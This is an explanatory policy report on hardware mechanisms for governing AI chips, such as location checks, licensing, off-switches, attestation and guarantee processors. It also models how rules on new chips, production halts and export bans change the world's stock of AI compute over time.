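Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. Blocks four times as large would still take up only 2% of the chip, so space is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

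The authority's own signing keys are a bigger worry, because anyone who stole them could unlock every chip and anyone who destroyed them all could shut every chip down. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence, using different keys for different batches of chips, and making licences last for days so there is time to fix a broken connection.

### Workload reports and guarantee processors

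Some rules depend on what a chip is doing, so a regulator would need more than a meter or a switch. A chip could sign reports on its own work using a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software can't read or change. On the H100, keys fixed at manufacture let the chip check its firmware when it starts and sign a statement about its state. Cloud companies already offer this to customers who want to keep their data private. With more work on the technology, a developer could use such reports to show that a training run stayed below a limit, or that a model got a certain score on a safety test, without handing over the model.

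In April 2026, Ansari wrote that this protection did not yet cover jobs spread across several GPUs, though Nvidia planned to add this support. Developers train leading models on thousands of GPUs, so the existing version is of little use for checking them. A report is also evidence only about the chips that sign it, so a developer would have to account for all of its other chips to show that it had not trained a forbidden model.

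*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design, called a flexHEG. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second "guarantee" processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could count operations, sign reports and combine them with reports from other devices. Thousands of devices could jointly certify that a model took less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure.

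The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. For example, it could halt a large training run until the model had taken a set of tests. Firmware updates, due perhaps every three months, would change the rules, and a device that missed one would stop working. The chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments could hold the power to approve updates. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the device's keys and could permanently disable the chip.

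China and the United States would each be unlikely to trust a guarantee processor that the other had designed alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own, with the device working only while the two processors agree. They think the extra cost would be tolerable if, for example, it raised the security system's share of the chip's cost from 5% to 10%. On a $32,000 H100, that would add $1,600.

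Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but a 1% chance if there were only 10. Random sampling would therefore protect much better against a large secret training project than against the theft of a single model.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

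### What firmware can do for chips already sold

How much of the chip stock a mechanism can cover depends on whether it needs new silicon. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes software and firmware changes from hardware added to a finished chip and from hardware built into the chip.

| Mechanism | On chips already sold | What new silicon would add |
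|---|---|---|
| Location by delay | Software for Blackwell, and a prototype on the H100 | Stronger protection for the identifying key |
| Offline licensing | Possible with firmware, but easier to bypass | Licence checks that the owner can't rewrite |
| Embedded off-switches | No | The whole mechanism |
| Workload reports | Limited reports from the H100 and later chips | Reports that are harder to forge |
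| FlexHEG | Only with added hardware | A guarantee processor inside the chip |

A firmware update affects only the chips whose owners install it, and owners of smuggled chips have no reason to. Nvidia might persuade some of them by making new software features depend on the update. An owner could also install the update for an inspection and later go back to an older version. H100s have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it as probably too weak. If it is, a secure version of the firmware approach would need new chips.

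Adding hardware takes longer because someone has to visit every machine. It could suit large data centres that want to prove they are following a rule, but it does nothing about chips that officials can't find.

Features that require new silicon take the longest, because designing a leading chip takes a year or more and a new security feature must also be tested before volume production. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If they started in January 2027, the first chips with metering would arrive between mid-2028 and early 2031, and metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

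Ansari warns that governments may not have that long. They can require these features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. An American requirement would not cover Huawei's chips.

### Industry objections and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill who used to design chips, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that of course they could track chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

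Nvidia's own product is better evidence because it already estimates chips' locations for paying customers. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that trade associations want proof that tracking works worldwide before the law takes effect, but oppose the deployment that would provide it. However, a tool that works for willing customers may not work against a determined smuggler, and nobody has tested such a tool worldwide.

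The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that also supports the bill, accepts that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large diversions, because a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Ansari similarly says that, for mechanisms in general, cheating should cost a company or criminal group more than complying, and a government that tampers with its own chips should leave evidence for inspectors. Few governments could afford to alter thousands of chips one by one, but one that secretly changed the design before production could compromise a whole generation of chips.

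Critics also say any required mechanism gives attackers a new way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American proposal that would have given the government access to encrypted phone calls. Only one commercial phone used the chip. Nvidia has said there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor (Taipei Times, 2025).

This objection is weak against location checks, which need only a chip's identity and the timing of its reply. It is much stronger against off-switches, because an attacker who took control of the licensing system could shut down data centres across a country. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the bill rules out kill switches. But Foster plans to propose a law next year that would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que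 sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Companies therefore have some reason to fear that tracking will lead to remote control.

Even the suspicion that chips can be switched off remotely can reduce sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that it could track and remotely disable its chips. Nvidia denied having any such backdoor, but the Chinese government told companies that year to stop buying the H20. Other governments might also hesitate to build their hospitals and banks on chips that the US government could switch off. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to shut down a country's reactors remotely. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip might reassure buyers, but no one has worked out such a system in detail.

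Supporters of location checks reply that the checks could make exports easier. If Washington could confirm that chips sent to Malaysia stayed there, it would have less reason to restrict sales to the whole country. The Atlantic Council presents tracking as an alternative to both broad bans and unchecked smuggling. Honest buyers would benefit, provided the government did relax its licensing in return. But a location check can't show whether a data centre is renting its chips to Chinese companies, which the November 2026 rule also restricts.

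## How quickly a rule on new chips changes the stock

A government can require a security feature in every new chip, stop factories from making more chips, or keep a country from buying them. None of these rules changes the chips already in data centres, so their effect in the first years depends on the ratio of old chips to new ones. A small model can illustrate this, though it is not a forecast because it assumes smooth growth and, to begin with, that owners never retire a chip.

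### A small model

Suppose that each year's sales, measured in H100e, are 2.5 times the previous year's, which is roughly the pace Epoch AI has found since 2024. If designers sold 100 units in the latest year, they sold 40 the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on, for a total of about 167. The latest year's sales are then 60% of everything ever sold. For any yearly growth factor g, the share of the stock sold in the last n years is:

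1 − g^(−n)

With g = 2.5, the share is 60% for the last year, 84% for the last two and 94% for the last three.

The real stock has been even younger. By Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, about 70% of the compute sold since the start of 2022 was sold in the four quarters to September 2025, and about 94% in the eight quarters to that date. This is partly because sales grew much more than 2.5-fold in 2023. The estimates also leave out chips sold before 2022 and some designers' sales before 2024, which makes the stock look slightly younger than it is.

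AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of predictions from 2025, contains a similar model. It projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027. On that path, the stock would have reached about 41 million by September 2026, close to the estimate of 42 million sold by then.

### Requiring a mechanism in every new chip

Suppose every new chip has to carry an on-chip mechanism, such as a meter or an off-switch, from a certain date. The share of the world's compute with the mechanism depends on how sales change after that date. The table assumes 2.5-fold growth until the rule takes effect.

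| Years after the rule | Sales keep growing 2.5-fold | Growth slows to 1.5-fold | Sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 47% | 38% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% | 55% |
| 3 | 94% | 81% | 64% |

In the flat case, the stock is 167 units when the rule starts and grows by 100 units each year. After three years, chips added since the rule started make up 300 of the 467 units, or 64%.

The growth rate in the 2.5-fold column is the least likely to last three years. The stock would have to grow from 42 million H100e to about 656 million, and buyers would have to spend around $7 trillion a year by the end. A government that plans for 94% coverage is therefore also assuming an enormous boom in AI investment.

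The share of chips covered rises more slowly than the share of computing power, because the new chips are faster. AI 2027 split its growth rate into a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips and a 1.65-fold yearly increase in production. If the number of chips grew 1.65-fold a year, 39% of them would have the mechanism after one year, 63% after two and 78% after three. After three years, over 90% of the world's computing power would be covered, but an inspector who had to visit the old chips would still have more than a fifth of the world's chips to visit.

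The speed also depends on whether the rule applies to all new chips or only to new designs, because factories keep making old designs for a while. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips made up about 41% of the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024 and about 95% three quarters later. Exempting existing designs would therefore delay the rule's effect by most of a year, or longer if buyers preferred chips without the mechanism and Nvidia kept making them.

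### The old chips keep their computing power

The share of computing power that comes from covered chips can rise while the stock of uncovered chips barely shrinks. Nvidia's change from Ampere to Hopper chips shows how this can happen. Epoch AI estimates that between early 2023 and the end of 2024, Hopper chips such as the H100 rose from 3% to 77% of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips, while Ampere chips fell from 86% to 21%. Yet Ampere's total computing power barely changed, from 8.4 × 10²⁰ to 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, even after an allowance for failed chips.

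If the stock is 42 million H100e when a rule requiring a mechanism in new chips takes effect, those 42 million remain outside the rule until their owners retire or modify them, however many new chips arrive.

That is far more than anyone needs to train a leading model. Take a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of the largest known run so far. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If developers get 40% of that speed over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip performs:

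990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

10²⁷ ÷ (3.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 290,000 H100s

With 8-bit arithmetic, about half as many would be enough. A single data centre had about 300,000 H100e in June 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 290,000 is 0.7% of the 42 million sold by September 2026. So even with 94% of the world's compute covered, the other 6% could in principle carry out more than 140 such runs at once.

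For that reason, the percentage covered is a good measure for only some purposes. If a government wants to know where most AI services run, or to keep the newest chips out of smugglers' hands, 94% is close to success. A limit on dangerous training runs depends more on how many uncovered chips one organisation could bring together unnoticed. Most old chips belong to large cloud companies, which governments can inspect, but smugglers had brought an estimated 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Though very uncertain, that estimate is more than twice what the 10²⁷ FLOP run needs.

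Persuading owners to update their chips' firmware could work much faster than waiting for old chips to be retired. If updates reached half of the old compute, the uncovered stock would halve at once, while retirement alone would take more than five years to do the same if chips last six. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) therefore describes mechanisms that work on existing chips as especially valuable. Petrie, who designed the embedded off-switch for future chips, thinks a firmware version would be the quickest to deploy. However, owners with something to hide are the least likely to install an update.

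### Design time enlarges the old stock

The years in the table start when the first chips with the mechanism go on sale, which could be long after a government decides to require them. Ansari gives a range of 18 months to four years for development. Factories keep selling chips without the mechanism throughout that time, and if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the uncovered stock grows by a factor of:

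2.5^1.5 ≈ 4 after 18 months

2.5⁴ ≈ 39 after four years

Even with flat sales, the stock of chips would nearly double in 18 months and more than triple in four years. A simple mechanism introduced early could therefore leave far fewer chips uncovered than a better one introduced two years later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* makes the same point about delay but gives no numbers.

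Ansari allows another four years for the mechanism to spread widely. In the model, coverage after four years would be 97% if sales grew 2.5-fold a year, but only 71% if sales stayed flat. So whether four years is cautious or optimistic depends almost entirely on how fast chip sales grow.

### Stopping production

A halt in production, the most drastic rule, would stop the stock of chips from growing but would take years to shrink it, because most chips would be young when the halt began and would have years of use left.

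The next table shows how much of the compute would remain if sales had grown 2.5-fold a year until the halt. The first column assumes that every chip lasts exactly six years, and the second exactly three. The third assumes that chip lifetimes follow a normal distribution with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, as Epoch AI did in its model of the stock of Nvidia chips.

| Years after the halt | Six-year life | Three-year life | Five years on average |
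|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 96% |
| 2 | 98% | 64% | 88% |
| 3 | 94% | 0% | 73% |
| 4 | 84% | 0% | 51% |
| 5 | 60% | 0% | 29% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The sudden drops to zero come from the assumption that all chips last equally long. Real chips would fail or wear out over a longer period, as in the last column, where about 0.8% of the compute is still working after eight years. Out of 42 million H100e, that would be about 340,000, enough for a 10²⁷ FLOP run.

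The service life of chips has little effect on the total stock of computing power while sales are growing fast. When Epoch AI cut the average life in its Nvidia model from nine years to three, estimated growth stayed at 2.3-fold a year and the estimated total fell by only about a quarter. If sales stopped, the world would still have most of its compute three years later with the longer average life, but almost none with the shorter one.

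A young stock also complicates a cap that allows only replacements. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, a sixth of them need replacing each year. But in a stock built up by 2.5-fold growth a year, less than 1% of the compute would retire in the first year under the cap, 24% in the fifth and 60% in the sixth. Factories would produce very little for the first three years, but in the sixth they would need to produce as much as in the last year before the cap to replace everything on time. Governments could avoid this by allowing a steady output from the start, but then the stock would grow for several years before it levelled off.

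Large AI developers could keep growing for a while after a halt by taking chips from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly a fifth of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow at most about fivefold. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year, they would reach that limit in about 14 months. In practice they would slow down sooner, because other customers also hold long-term contracts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that such contracts keep OpenAI's rented chips in its fleet for several years.

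Better algorithms would also keep making the remaining chips more useful, unless governments restricted research as well. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the number of H100s needed in the example would fall from 290,000 to about 97,000 after one year, 32,000 after two and 11,000 after three. With a six-year chip life, the old stock would lose only 6% of its computing power over those three years, so it could support about 25 times as many training runs of the same quality as on the day of the halt.

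Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed compute limit to go out of date in this way. They suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. The limit would then keep up with known progress, but regulators could act only after someone had trained the more efficient model.

### Cutting off one country

When a country can no longer obtain new chips, its share of the world's compute falls quickly even if all its old chips keep working. China has received about 10% of new computing power since 2022. If it added nothing from now on while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, its share would fall to:

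10% ÷ 2.5 = 4% after one year

4% ÷ 2.5 = 1.6% after two years

If world sales stayed flat instead, China's share would be 6.3% after one year and 4.5% after two. An export ban thus widens the gap more when the rest of the world is buying heavily.

China's absolute compute would hardly change in either case. Its tenth of the 42 million H100e is 4.2 million, in principle enough for 14 simultaneous runs of 10²⁷ FLOP. If chips last six years and China's are about as old as the world's, 98% of that compute would remain after two years. Chinese companies may lose chips somewhat faster if their stock is older or if they can't get spare parts from Nvidia.

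Supporters of export controls who care about the military or industrial balance would point to the fall from 10% to 1.6%. Critics would answer that China could still train a model twice the size of today's largest.

A country with its own chip industry would still add some chips. If Huawei kept adding about 0.9 million H100e a year, its estimated output for 2026, China would have 6 million H100e after two years. That would be 2.3% of the world stock if the world stock grew 2.5-fold a year.

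### Buying before the deadline

A rule announced in advance gives buyers a reason to stockpile, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory in late 2024. Worldwide, a shortage of memory and wafers limits how many extra chips buyers can stockpile. Suppose factories sold 120 units instead of 100 in the last year before a rule, and buyers then bought 20 fewer the year after. Coverage after one year would be 55% instead of 60%, which is a modest loss. Even a one-fifth increase in output would be difficult at short notice.

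A single country can increase its stock much more before a ban, because it can outbid other buyers for chips that factories are making anyway. If a country that normally took 10% of sales doubled its purchases for one year before a ban, its stock when the ban began would be 60% larger. Its share of the world's compute would then fall from 16% to 2.6% in two years, instead of from 10% to 1.6%. The extra purchases would delay its relative decline by only about six months, but the country would have 60% more compute for as long as the chips lasted.

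ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Southeast Asia, which would have added about a quarter to China's estimated 4.6 million H100e. The US government returned those applications, and its November 2026 rule on remote access took effect within days, leaving little time to stock up.

Governments have to give long notice of a rule that requires new silicon, because chip designers need at least 18 months to prepare. Buyers will therefore know about the rule well before it takes effect. Aarne and Petrie list stockpiling legal chips that lack their proposed guarantee processor as one of the main ways to get round such a system. They want an international registry to cover chips with and without the processor, as well as data centres and factories. Officials could also base the rule on the date of installation instead of the date of sale, so that chips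 still in a warehouse when it took effect would not be exempt.

### Keeping old chips longer

The model treats service life as fixed, but owners decide when to retire most chips, and they keep them longer when new ones are scarce. When computing power ran short in 2026, rents for H100s rose instead of falling. After a halt in production, owners would have even more reason to repair old machines, take parts from broken ones or run chips at lower power to make them last.

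If owners kept their chips for nine years instead of six, 94% of the compute would remain six years after a halt, compared with none in the table's six-year column. Even the V100s that now sell for $60 might be worth running again, since their main drawback is that newer chips do the same work with much less electricity. Better software would also help, as it has already made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. A halt would therefore probably lead owners to keep chips longer, even though the governments behind it were counting on them to be retired.

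Requiring a mechanism could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to AI without a supervised alternative pushes users towards channels that nobody monitors. A chip without a meter or an off-switch could become one of those channels, and would be worth more to someone avoiding the rules than to an ordinary customer. The effect on the whole market should be small as long as chips with the mechanism are faster and plentiful, because ordinary customers would still prefer them.

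Owners who replace chips early because power is scarce may sell the old ones, which then stay in the stock. Epoch AI calculates that if Nvidia's chips stay with their first owner for three years, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. But for the first few years after a rule on new chips, all the second-hand chips would be ones the rule doesn't cover, and they would be moving from large, well-known data centres to smaller owners.

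### What governments could do about the old stock

Because chips are retired so slowly, the more ambitious proposals don't rely on retirement. The MIRI treaty would have governments find existing chips and gather them in declared facilities within 120 days, long before a halt in production could have much effect. Scher and colleagues compare this with the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. The proposed treaty's technical body could also ask a country to move its chips into fewer facilities. Governments would try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which should give inspectors less to examine and less reason to look at equipment outside the treaty.

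*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that governments start before there is any treaty. They could track the resale of H100s and require large computing providers to report where their data centres are. They could also offer tax breaks or help with infrastructure to universities and start-ups that put their few chips in a large shared site. The paper accepts that centralising chips may not be politically feasible. It also advises against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, which foreign inspectors would have great difficulty entering.

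These steps would cost much less now than after several more years of growth. A register that missed 5% of the world's chips today would miss about 2 million H100e. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a register that started two years later with the same error rate would miss about 13 million.
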